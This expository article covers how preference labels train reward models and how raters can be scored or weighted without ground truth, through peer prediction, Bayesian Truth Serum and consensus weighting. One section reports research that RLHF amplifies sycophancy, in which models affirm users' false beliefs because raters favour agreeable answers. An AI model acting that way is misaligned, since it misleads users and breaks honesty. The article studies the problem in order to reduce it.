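# Peer prediction and consensus-based weighting of human raters in preference data for reward models

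## How preference labels train a reward model and what "reliable" can mean

Developers use human judgment to teach AI language models which responses people want. A person called a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and reports which is better. The recorded choice is a preference label. Developers use many thousands of labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. They then train the language model further to favor responses with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

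Some labels are careless, and most pairs have no recorded correct choice to check them against. Two lines of work try to deal with careless labels without one. Consensus-based weighting fits a statistical model to all the labels together, uses the model's estimated preference (the learned consensus) in place of a correct answer, and gives raters whose labels fit it more influence on training. Peer prediction scores each rater's report against other raters' reports, under rules that reward honest reporting. How much either can help depends on how labels are used in training and what counts as a reliable label.

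### From a choice to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a version of the procedure that later projects largely kept. They showed raters pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 of the resulting comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained the model to predict which summary the rater had picked. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write summaries that scored higher. They penalized it for drifting far from the original model because the scores mean little on text unlike the reward model's training data.

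Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. In reverse, if a share $p$ of labels favours one response, the implied gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, by minimising the loss

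$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

an average over all labels in which $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected. A label that contradicts the current scores adds a lot to the loss, and a label that fits them adds little. Nothing in the formula records who gave the label, so a hurried rater has the same pull as a careful one.

Raters often report both which response they prefer and how much better it is. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point and eight-point scales for this. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a binary choice for training. AI models now supply some labels too, and Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems is unknown.

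Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result. If training maximises the score minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible language model $\pi$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula and leaves a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

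$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) thus trains on the same labels under the same assumption, and bad labels harm it for the same reasons.

### Random noise and shared bias

Label noise means labels that differ from what the same rater would report after a careful reading. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who reads carefully and reports her view with probability $\eta$, and otherwise flips a coin. If a share $p$ of careful raters prefers response A, then A gets a share $\eta p+\frac{1-\eta}{2}$ of the labels.

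Take a pair on which 80% of careful raters prefer A, so that the true gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. Now let one label in five be a coin flip. A wins $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.5=74\%$ of the labels, and the inferred gap shrinks to $\ln(0.74/0.26)=1.05$. The reward model understates A's lead but still puts A first. In this model the order survives any amount of coin-flipping short of 100%, because A's share equals $\frac12+\eta(p-\frac12)$, which stays on the same side of one half as $p$. The price is data. Telling A's majority from an even split takes roughly $1/\eta^2$ times as many labels, here a little over one and a half times. (Half of all coin flips land where a careful reading would have, so one coin flip in five amounts to a label-noise rate of one in ten.)

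Label errors do more harm in real training than this arithmetic implies. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, show that the average loss is the sum of a loss on correct labels and a loss on wrong ones, weighted by the error rate. A large model can lower the second part by memorising the errors. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, cite a 2024 result by Gao and colleagues in which ten more percentage points of noise could lower the trained model's win rate by tens of points.

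A bias that raters share can reverse the reward model's ranking. Suppose that two labels in five go to response B because it agrees with an opinion the user voiced in the prompt, and that the rest are careful labels, which favor A 80% of the time. A now wins $0.6\times0.8=48\%$ of the labels, the inferred gap is −0.08, and the reward model ranks B above A. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of −0.08 more precise. If every rater followed the bias every time, they would all agree perfectly.

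Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's belief even when the belief is false. They derive when raters' lean toward agreeable responses gives those responses a higher average reward than corrections. When this happens, even light training to increase the reward makes agreement more frequent. In their experiments such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may also err in the same direction, and quality control based on disagreement would then miss the error. The argument is structural, and the paper does not measure the size of the effect.

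### Why many pairs have no correct answer

Developers use preference labels mostly for comparisons that no proof checker, test suite or similar check can settle. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from NVIDIA, mentions stories, whose pace and plot no program can verify. Even on factual prompts, the chosen response only has to be better than the other one, so the choice can teach the model something when both are wrong.

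Disagreement among raters does not show that any of them made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs on which raters disagreed and traced most of the disagreement to factors such as length, format or an ambiguous prompt.

An expert who relabels a pair can catch a factual error that raters missed. On questions of taste, the expert's label is just another opinion, and a rater's agreement with it reveals little about the rater's effort. In the example above, a careful rater agrees with a careful expert from the same population 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). A rater who flips a coin on every fifth pair agrees 64.4% of the time. On a pair that divides careful people evenly, agreement is 50% however careful the rater is. Liu and colleagues calculated that on three of four datasets, an inspector would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to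 separate careful from careless work with tolerable error, even if the inspector knew the true preference probabilities. A company that can afford that much expert time could have the experts label the data instead, but it would then need a way to check them.

The developer's own judgment does not provide a consistent standard either. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and they trained and monitored raters for agreement with those judgments. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

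### Three senses of "reliable"

Even without a correct answer, "reliable" can mean several things. A label is *repeatable* if the same rater gives it again when she sees the pair a second time. Self-consistency is how often that happens, and repeated-item tests measure it directly. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses to their own queries a second time after three days. They picked the same side in 68.0% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

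A label is *faithful* if it reports what the rater thinks after careful reading. Nobody else can observe this, because only she has access to her signal, which is what she privately perceives. She may also have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding a view. They found a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

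A label is *on target* if it matches the standard the developer has chosen, or the preferences of the population the developer wants to serve. The same label may be on target for a children's tutor and off target for a legal assistant.

A rater can have some of these properties without the others. A rater who always picks the longer response without reading is repeatable but unfaithful. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developer meant emotionally supportive, can be repeatable and faithful but off target, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect her. A careful rater who finds two responses nearly equal may well change her mind, so low self-consistency on close pairs is weak evidence of carelessness. A rater score therefore needs to be tested against each property separately. Agreement with a learned consensus, by itself, measures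 fit with the other raters, which helps identify on-target raters only if those other raters resemble the people the developer has in mind.

### Estimates of noise and disagreement

Estimates for preference datasets run from under 2% to almost half, largely because they measure different things.

| Source and date | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, October 2024 | MultiPref | Pairs on which raters diverge | 39% |
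| Zhang and colleagues, October 2024 | HelpSteer2 | Pairs on which raters diverge | 24% |
| Ghafouri and colleagues, April 2026 | PRISM | Near-identical items that one rater scores at least 15 points apart (of 100) | 19.9% |
| Ghafouri and colleagues, April 2026 | PluriHarms | Similar prompts that one rater scores at least 15 points apart (of 100) | 35.7% |
| Pan and colleagues, May 2026 | PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback | Labels that error-detection software flags | 1.4%, 3.6%, 6.1% |
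| Pan and colleagues, May 2026 | HH-RLHF, SHP | Labels that error-detection software flags | 39.0%, 47.8% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, October 2026 | Users' own queries | Same rater picks the other side, or neither, three days later | 32.0% |

Older figures for plain agreement between raters are similar. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the raters who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3%. Cao and colleagues, again citing Gao and colleagues, write that often 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern datasets are corrupted or inconsistent.

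The figures from Pan and colleagues call for the most caution. Their software, Cleanlab, flags labels that conflict with a fitted model's predictions, so "noise" here includes any sincere preference the model failed to predict. If 47.8% of the binary labels in SHP were actually wrong, they would be barely more accurate than coin tosses. They also score responses one at a time, so a response that won against a weak rival can look mislabelled, which may explain part of the high numbers.

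High agreement can be misleading as well. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, on a scale where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect. They first kept only the three labels per pair that agreed best and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. Zhang and colleagues kept the dissenting labels and got 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The comparison is rough because the datasets and tasks differ, but removing dissent raises kappa whether or not the dissenters were wrong.

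Filtering can also change the majority label. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters had given harm scores about 13 points lower on average, on a 0–100 scale. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a directional bias, though random answers would also pull high scores toward the middle of the scale.

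### Paying by a score and weighting by a score

One way a company can use a rater's score is to set her pay. This works by changing her behavior, because she knows the rule in advance and decides how carefully to read. Liu and colleagues study such contracts, with either a bonus for passing a threshold or pay that rises in proportion to the score, when the company sees only a noisy measure such as agreement on repeated pairs. The test of a payment rule is whether careful, honest reporting earns the rater more than anything else she could do.

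The company can instead leave her pay alone and weight her labels. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i w_{k(i)}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

where $w_{k(i)}$ is the weight of the rater who gave label $i$. RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, belongs to this family, though it sets a weight for each label and draws on an estimate of the rater's reliability to do so. The developer can apply weights after all the labels are in, without the raters' knowledge, and their behaviour need not change at all. What matters then is whether the high weights go to the better labels.

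A score can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, self-consistency may sort raters tolerably well as long as none of them knows about it. Once a bonus depends on it, a rater can earn the full amount by always choosing the longer response. Weighting raters can also easily turn into paying them by score, since a weight affects pay as soon as the developer offers more work to highly weighted raters.

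## Peer prediction as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it

A developer who wants to pay raters by score but has no correct answers can compare each rater's labels with another rater's. The obvious rule is to pay both a bonus if their reports on the same item match. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, showed how this rule can reward false reports and designed a score that rewards honest ones. *Management Science* published the paper in 2005, and the field of peer prediction takes its name from their method.

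### Why pay for agreement hides unusual experiences

When an eBay seller has an excellent record, a buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, because one bad sale is weak evidence against hundreds of good ones. If her pay depends on matching the next buyer's report, she will report a good experience, and the site will lose the negative reports it most needs.

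Expert knowledge can be lost in the same way. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a player in an image-labeling game who recognizes an Iberian lynx. Few other players will know the species, so she earns more by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx".

Paying raters for agreement rewards honesty only if each rater, whatever she perceives, thinks her peer more likely than not perceived the same. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) points out that correlation between raters does not guarantee this. After a bad experience, a buyer might raise her estimate of the next buyer's risk of a bad experience from 5% to 10%, but she would still do better to report a good one. Miller and colleagues based their score on this kind of change in probability.

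### The model and its numbers

In their worked example, a product is either good or bad, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each. A rater has a good experience (signal $h$) with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Otherwise she has a bad experience (signal $l$). The raters and the organizer who pays them all know these numbers. The signals are independent given quality, so once we know whether the product is good, one rater's experience tells us nothing more about another's.

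Before anyone tries the product, the chance of $h$ is $0.5\times0.85+0.5\times0.45=0.65$. Now suppose a rater perceives $l$. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the product is good falls to $0.5\times0.15/0.35=0.214$. The chance that another rater perceives $h$ is then

$$g(h\mid l)=0.214\times0.85+0.786\times0.45=0.54.$$

If she perceives $h$ instead, the same steps give $g(h\mid h)=0.71$. (The preprint has 0.51 in one place, which is a misprint. Its later calculations use 0.71.)

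The two signals lead to different beliefs about the other rater, 0.54 and 0.71. Miller and colleagues call this property stochastic relevance. A rater's signal is stochastically relevant for a peer's if each possible signal implies a different probability distribution for what the peer perceived. They prove that when signals depend on quality, stochastic relevance fails only by numerical coincidence.

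If raters are paid for agreeing with a peer, a rater who perceives $l$ matches an honest peer 54% of the time by reporting $h$ and 46% of the time by reporting $l$, so she has an incentive to hide her bad experience.

### Scoring the belief behind the report

The organizer assigns each rater a reference rater, another person who judges the same product. The organizer uses the first rater's report to work out what someone with that signal would believe about the reference rater's report, then scores that belief against the report the reference rater gives. The first rater only has to report her signal.

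The score must come from a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster her highest expected score only when she states the probabilities she believes. The logarithmic rule is the simplest. If the rater reports $a$ and the reference rater reports $r$, the rater's score is $\ln g(r\mid a)$, where $g(r\mid a)$ is the probability of $r$ implied by $a$. Quadratic and spherical rules also work.

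Not every plausible formula is proper. Suppose the organizer paid the probability $g(r\mid a)$ itself. A rater who perceives $l$ would expect $0.54\times0.54+0.46\times0.46=0.50$ from reporting honestly and $0.54\times0.71+0.46\times0.29=0.52$ from reporting $h$, so she would lie. The logarithm prevents this by penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. A report of $h$ earns $\ln 0.71=-0.34$ if the reference rater also reports $h$, but $\ln 0.29=-1.24$ if the reference rater reports $l$. A report of $l$ carries less risk, earning $-0.62$ and $-0.78$ in the same two cases.

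The table gives expected results when the reference rater is honest, using probabilities rounded to two decimals as in the paper.

| Signal | Report | Chance of agreement | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l$ | $l$ (honest) | 0.46 | −0.69 |
| $l$ | $h$ | 0.54 | −0.75 |
| $h$ | $h$ (honest) | 0.71 | −0.60 |
| $h$ | $l$ | 0.29 | −0.66 |

Honesty gives the higher score after either signal, even though a rater who honestly reports $l$ will disagree with her peer more often than not. Negative scores can still be used as pay, because adding 1.24 to every score makes all payments zero or more without changing any incentive.

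### Why honesty is a strict equilibrium

The proof assumes that the reference rater is honest, so her report equals her signal. The first rater has not seen that signal and can only forecast it from her own signal. If she reports her own signal truthfully, the organizer computes the same forecast she does, because he starts from the same prior and the same signal probabilities. If she reports anything else, stochastic relevance ensures that he computes a different forecast. A strictly proper rule gives her a strictly lower expected score for any forecast other than her own. The same reasoning applies to every rater, so honest reporting by all is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any rater who alone departs from it lowers her expected score.

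With the logarithmic rule, the expected loss from reporting $a$ after perceiving $s$ is

$$\sum_r g(r\mid s)\,\ln\frac{g(r\mid s)}{g(r\mid a)},$$

which is zero if the two forecasts coincide and positive otherwise. In the example it is about 0.06 for a rater who perceives $l$ and reports $h$.

That small difference matters when rating takes effort. A rater who skips the product and always reports $h$ gets about −0.66 on average when others are honest, only 0.024 less than an honest rater. Miller and colleagues point out that the organizer can multiply all scores by a constant until the effort is worthwhile. With these numbers, the gap between the highest and lowest payment has to be about 37 times the cost of the effort. If a careful judgment takes 50 cents' worth of a rater's time, her pay must vary by almost $19 depending on what one other person reports.

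### The equilibrium in which everyone reports *h*

Suppose that all raters report $h$ whatever they perceive. Each earns $\ln 0.71=-0.34$ every time. A rater who reports $l$ instead gets $\ln 0.54=-0.62$, so nobody gains by deviating alone, and this is an uninformative equilibrium. It pays better than honesty, which earns $0.65\times(-0.60)+0.35\times(-0.69)=-0.63$ on average, and raters don't have to try the product. It is also an equilibrium for all raters to always report $l$, but that pays −0.78, which is less than honesty.

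Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, worked out every equilibrium of the mechanism with two signals and found between seven and nine, some of which involve random reports. Their analysis uses the threshold belief at which a rater should switch reports. In the example, a rater does best to report $h$ whenever she thinks the chance that her reference rater will report $h$ is above about 0.63. When everyone else is honest, she puts that chance at 0.54 after seeing $l$ and 0.71 after seeing $h$, so she does best to report honestly. But if a fifth of the other raters always report $h$, her belief after seeing $l$ rises to 0.63, and she no longer has an incentive to report $l$. Each additional rater who always reports $h$ strengthens the incentive for others to do the same. A fairly small group of careless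 raters can therefore remove careful raters' incentive to be honest.

Choosing a different scoring rule does not always help. Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that with two signals, two raters and a single task, any mechanism that asks only for signals and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues describe this result in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). The problem has also appeared in a 2014 experiment, cited by Kong and colleagues, in which people were truthful less often under peer-prediction payments than for a flat fee.

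To guard against collusion among raters, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing reference raters at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and sending some products to an outside expert. With three or more raters, the organizer can also balance the budget by subtracting from each rater's score another rater's score that she cannot affect. The payments then sum to zero, so collusion cannot increase the raters' total pay. Colluding can still save them effort, since honest raters also average zero under this scheme but have to evaluate the products.

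Kong and colleagues add a penalty that a rater pays whenever all the other raters give the same report. Her own report cannot trigger it, so her incentives don't change, but raters in a group that always reports $h$ pay it every time. The group has to be large enough that honest raters rarely all agree by chance. For a product that satisfies between 50% and 90% of customers, they calculate that 30 raters are enough. Developers rarely collect close to 30 labels for one pair of chatbot responses.

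### Shuffled responses and what raters know about one another

If the developer shows a pair of chatbot responses in random order, "the first is better" and "the second is better" are equally likely reports in advance, unlike good and bad ratings of an eBay seller. Because the prior is exactly one half, any positive correlation between raters raises the chance of agreement above one half, so paying raters for agreement encourages honest reports. The logarithmic score then has only two values, one for a match and one for a mismatch, so Miller and colleagues' mechanism is equivalent to paying for agreement.

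Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, make this one-half assumption for a family of comparison models that includes Bradley–Terry. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, prove that paying for agreement rewards honesty in a broad class of ranking models in which the items look alike in advance and raters' errors more often preserve the true order of two items than reverse it. When others are honest, an honest rater is also at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given level of pay, so the result covers raters who dislike risk. For the 2005 mechanism, Miller and colleagues assume that raters care only about their average score, and suggest paying in lottery tickets or averaging over several reference raters where that is false. The 2026 paper also notes that shuffling prevents raters from coordinating on a fixed answer such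 as "always the first".

Shuffling the order of responses does not remove a shared habit of picking the longer one, because the length moves with the response. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalized chatbots, every extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being a person's favorite by 1.15. At that rate, a response that is 500 characters longer than an otherwise similar rival has odds of about two to one, or a 67% chance of winning. That is close to the 65% chance of $h$ in the worked example. A rater who prefers the shorter response is in the same position as the buyer with the bad experience, and being paid for agreement may lead her to hide her preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects evidence of similar advantages for responses that sound assertive or agree with the user.

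The developer could include length in the prior and use the logarithmic score. This restores honesty only if the prior includes everything a rater might use to guess her peers' reports. Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "Yes Man", an employee who has an opinion about a project and a good idea of what the boss will think. No scoring rule can extract the employee's opinion without some of that guess about the boss. They suggest asking about separate dimensions, as restaurant guides do with food, decor and service, until nothing a rater leaves out helps to predict the next report. For chatbots, that could mean separate questions about accuracy, tone and length.

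Independence given quality is also doubtful, since raters share tastes and sometimes software. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, could consult search engines and leading chatbots while they labeled. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured a model's influence on people's labels in a related task, tagging quotations by theme. When people saw a GPT model's suggestions, agreement between their combined labels and the model's own was 0.32 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for an unassisted crowd. The proof of honesty can still hold under such dependence, because it needs only the correct probability of one report given another, which a developer could estimate directly. But two raters who ask the same chatbot will agree whether or not the chatbot is right.

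### Weak signals, different tastes and missing reference raters

Stochastic relevance almost always holds in the strict sense, but it may be too weak for a bonus to make careful reading worthwhile. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three people chose between responses, and pairs of them agreed 57.6% of the time on average. If each response is equally likely to be chosen, a \$1 bonus for agreement earns a careful rater 57.6 cents on average and a rater who guesses 50 cents, a difference of 7.6 cents. One pair agreed only 49.1% of the time, so a bonus based on their agreement would reward neither for reading carefully.

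Raters without a stable view have even less to gain from careful reading, and they may be common. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median rater in the PRISM ratings gave conflicting scores to more than half of the pairs of similar items they rated.

Low agreement can also come from differences in taste. Miller and colleagues consider harsh and lenient critics, and fans of action movies and of romantic comedies. They propose sorting raters into types, estimating how often each type likes each kind of product, and computing the forecast for the reference rater's type. They suggest borrowing the methods that websites use to recommend movies. A developer who follows this advice needs many honest past labels from each rater.

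The mechanism also needs a prior, which Miller and colleagues would estimate from past ratings. They illustrate this with nine types of product, which please 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of raters. In their example, the chance of $h$ starts at 0.50, rises to 0.59 after one report of $h$, and returns to 0.50 after a report of $l$. For chatbots, the types would be pairs on which 10%, 20% or more of raters prefer, say, the longer response. To estimate how common each type is, a developer needs several labels on each of many pairs. The estimate can go out of date when a new model writes the responses, and it will reflect any carelessness in the past ratings.

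A rater may also disagree with the developer's prior. She might know that most of her colleagues are programmers who like terse answers. She can then gain by misreporting her rating so that the forecast computed from it moves closer to her own. Miller and colleagues propose letting raters state such beliefs, preferably before they see the item. This is a lot of extra work for a label that takes a minute or two, and later mechanisms don't need a known prior.

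A binary label also leaves out much of what the rater perceives. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) treat the signal as a number and ask raters to report "high" if it exceeds a threshold. When raters are paid for agreeing, a threshold of 0, the middle of the distribution, is an equilibrium. With a threshold of 0.1, a rater whose signal is 0.11 should report "high", but she believes her peer has only a 48% chance of reporting "high", so she reports "low". As raters near the threshold switch, the effective threshold rises until everyone reports "low".

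The instruction "pick the better response" puts the threshold in the middle. A guideline such as "pick the shorter response unless the longer one is clearly better" moves it away from the middle, and paying raters for agreement could then push them toward always picking the shorter response. Miller and colleagues showed that if there are only two types of product, the quadratic rule with suitably placed thresholds makes honest coarse reports an equilibrium, but they left more complex cases open.

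Every version of the mechanism requires a second label on the same pair, and many datasets lack one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most of one source dataset because most of its comparisons had only one label each. A developer could collect second labels for a random tenth of the pairs, without telling raters which, and multiply the payments on those pairs by ten. Average incentives would stay the same, but payments would vary even more.

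Raters also have to believe that honest reporting is in their interest. An honest rater will sometimes get a low score through bad luck and may blame her honesty for it. Miller and colleagues expected few raters to check the mathematics, so they proposed that outside experts or auditors vouch for the system. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind and found most of them too complex to explain to raters. If raters do not understand how their reports affect their pay, the incentives do not work.

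## Bayesian Truth Serum and answers more common than predicted

Miller and colleagues' score works only if the organizer knows what each signal implies about other people's reports. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, which doesn't require this knowledge. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

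### Two questions and two scores

Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of people who give answer $k$, $y_k^r$ the share that person $r$ predicts for it, and $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If person $r$ gives answer $a$, her score is

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar x_a}{\bar y_a}}_{\text{information score}}+\;\alpha\underbrace{\sum_k \bar x_k\ln\frac{y^r_k}{\bar x_k}}_{\text{prediction score}}.$$

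The information score is positive if the rater's answer is more common than predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so it rewards accuracy like the logarithmic rule in the last section. The organizer chooses the weight $\alpha$, and at $\alpha=1$ the scores in a group sum to zero.

Suppose 40% of raters choose response B, but all raters predicted that 25% would. Those who chose B earn an information score of $\ln(0.40/0.25)=0.47$, and those who chose A earn $\ln(0.60/0.75)=-0.22$. Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate forecast. A weight based on agreement with the majority would instead rank those who chose A higher.

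### Why honesty pays in a large group

People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about others, so those who prefer B usually give higher estimates of B's popularity than those who prefer A. Someone who prefers B therefore expects the average prediction to understate B's share, because it includes the lower estimates from people who prefer A. Likewise, someone who prefers A expects the average to understate A's share. Weaver and Prelec (2013) point out in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that each person then expects the highest score from her true answer, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

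The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, that signals are independent once we know the true split of opinion in the population, and that the group is too large for one person to change the shares. Call the true split $w$, so that a share $w_k$ of people perceive $k$. If the others are honest, answer $k$ gets a share $w_k$, and a peer who perceived $s$ predicts $\Pr(k\mid s)$ for it. By Bayes' rule,

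$$\frac{w_k}{\Pr(k\mid s)}=\frac{\Pr(w\mid s,k)}{\Pr(w\mid s)}.$$

The information score for answering $k$ is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over all peers. Her answer affects only the numerator, the probability that someone who knew both $s$ and $k$ would assign to the true split. By answering $k$, she in effect submits a forecast of $w$ based on $k$ and a peer's signal, which is scored by the logarithmic rule. That rule is strictly proper, so her expected score is highest when she reports the signal she actually perceived.

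In Miller and colleagues' product example, if the group is very large and honest, a rater who has a bad experience expects an information score of 0.15 if she reports it and −0.19 if she hides it. After a good experience, she expects 0.04 for honesty and −0.34 for lying. These gaps are roughly six times as large as under the earlier score, because a whole crowd's answers give more information about the product than one reference rater's report. The organizer can compute these scores without knowing any of the probabilities in the example.

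The uninformative equilibrium still exists, but it no longer scores higher than honesty. If all raters choose A and predict that all will, everyone scores zero, which is also the average for an honest group at $\alpha=1$. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, prove that in a large group no shared rule for misreporting gives a higher average information score than honesty. However, lazy raters still save effort, and a group whose members all report the opposite of what they perceive scores exactly the same as an honest one.

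### A version for three raters

Prelec's guarantee requires a large enough group, and the necessary size depends on a prior that the organizer does not know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 conference paper, gives an example of how the score can fail with three people. A person who perceives $h$ assigns probability 0.764 to another person perceiving $h$, while a person who perceives $l$ assigns it probability 0.339. In a very large group, someone who perceives $h$ expects an information score of 0.19 from honesty and −0.24 from lying. In a group of three, she expects a total score of −0.45 from honesty and +0.30 from reporting $l$.

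The reversal happens because the mechanism counts so few reports. To score one person against a peer, it leaves out both of their reports and calculates the actual share of each answer from the third person's report, plus one imaginary $h$ report and one imaginary $l$ report so that no share is zero. The share of $h$ can then only be 1/3 or 2/3. Even 2/3 is below the 76% that an honest person who perceived $h$ predicts, so $h$ can hardly ever be more common than predicted.

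Their robust version scores each rater, say Ann, using two others, Bea and Cat. It takes Bea's prediction $y$ of the share of $h$ reports and shifts it up by $\delta$ if Ann reports $h$ and down by $\delta$ if she reports $l$, where $\delta$ is the smaller of $y$ and $1-y$. It then scores the shifted prediction against Cat's report with the quadratic rule, which gives a forecast $q$ a score of $2q-q^2$ if Cat reports $h$ and $1-q^2$ if she reports $l$. Ann receives a second score for her own prediction under the same rule.

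Honesty earns a higher expected score because the quadratic rule penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from the true probability. Suppose that Ann perceives $h$ and Bea perceives $l$. Bea's prediction is 0.339, and the mechanism shifts it to 0.678 if Ann is honest or to 0 if she lies. Someone who knew both signals would put the chance that Cat perceives $h$ at 0.664, so honesty brings the forecast much closer. Ann's expected score, averaged over what Bea might perceive, is 0.79 if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies.

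The result holds for any group of three or more, and no payment is negative, but the mechanism handles only two possible answers. It also brings back the uninformative equilibrium that pays well. If all three report $h$ and predict 100%, each earns 2, the most the rule can pay, while Ann expects about 1.61 if everyone is honest.

Both versions assume a common prior. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, drop that assumption by asking the rater for a prediction before she sees the item and another report afterwards, so that the change reveals her signal. This design fits response pairs awkwardly because, if the developer shuffles the order, the sensible prediction before seeing any pair is 50%. To capture how a rater expects others to judge a long or flattering response, the developer would have to ask her after a quick look and again after a careful reading.

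### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can be used to choose an answer instead of to pay people. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose selecting whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes. Suppose that 60% say yes, and that 90% would if it were true. People who know these two rates but not which one applies will predict a figure between them. The actual figure is 60%, so "yes" is less common than predicted, and the rule correctly selects "no". In practice, those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people will get it wrong.

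Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. In the general knowledge study, people predicted a split between 40% and 60% on 81% of items, which left the rule few chances to overturn a majority. On the items where people also stated their confidence, the rule made 22.2% fewer errors than picking the answer with the most confident supporters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

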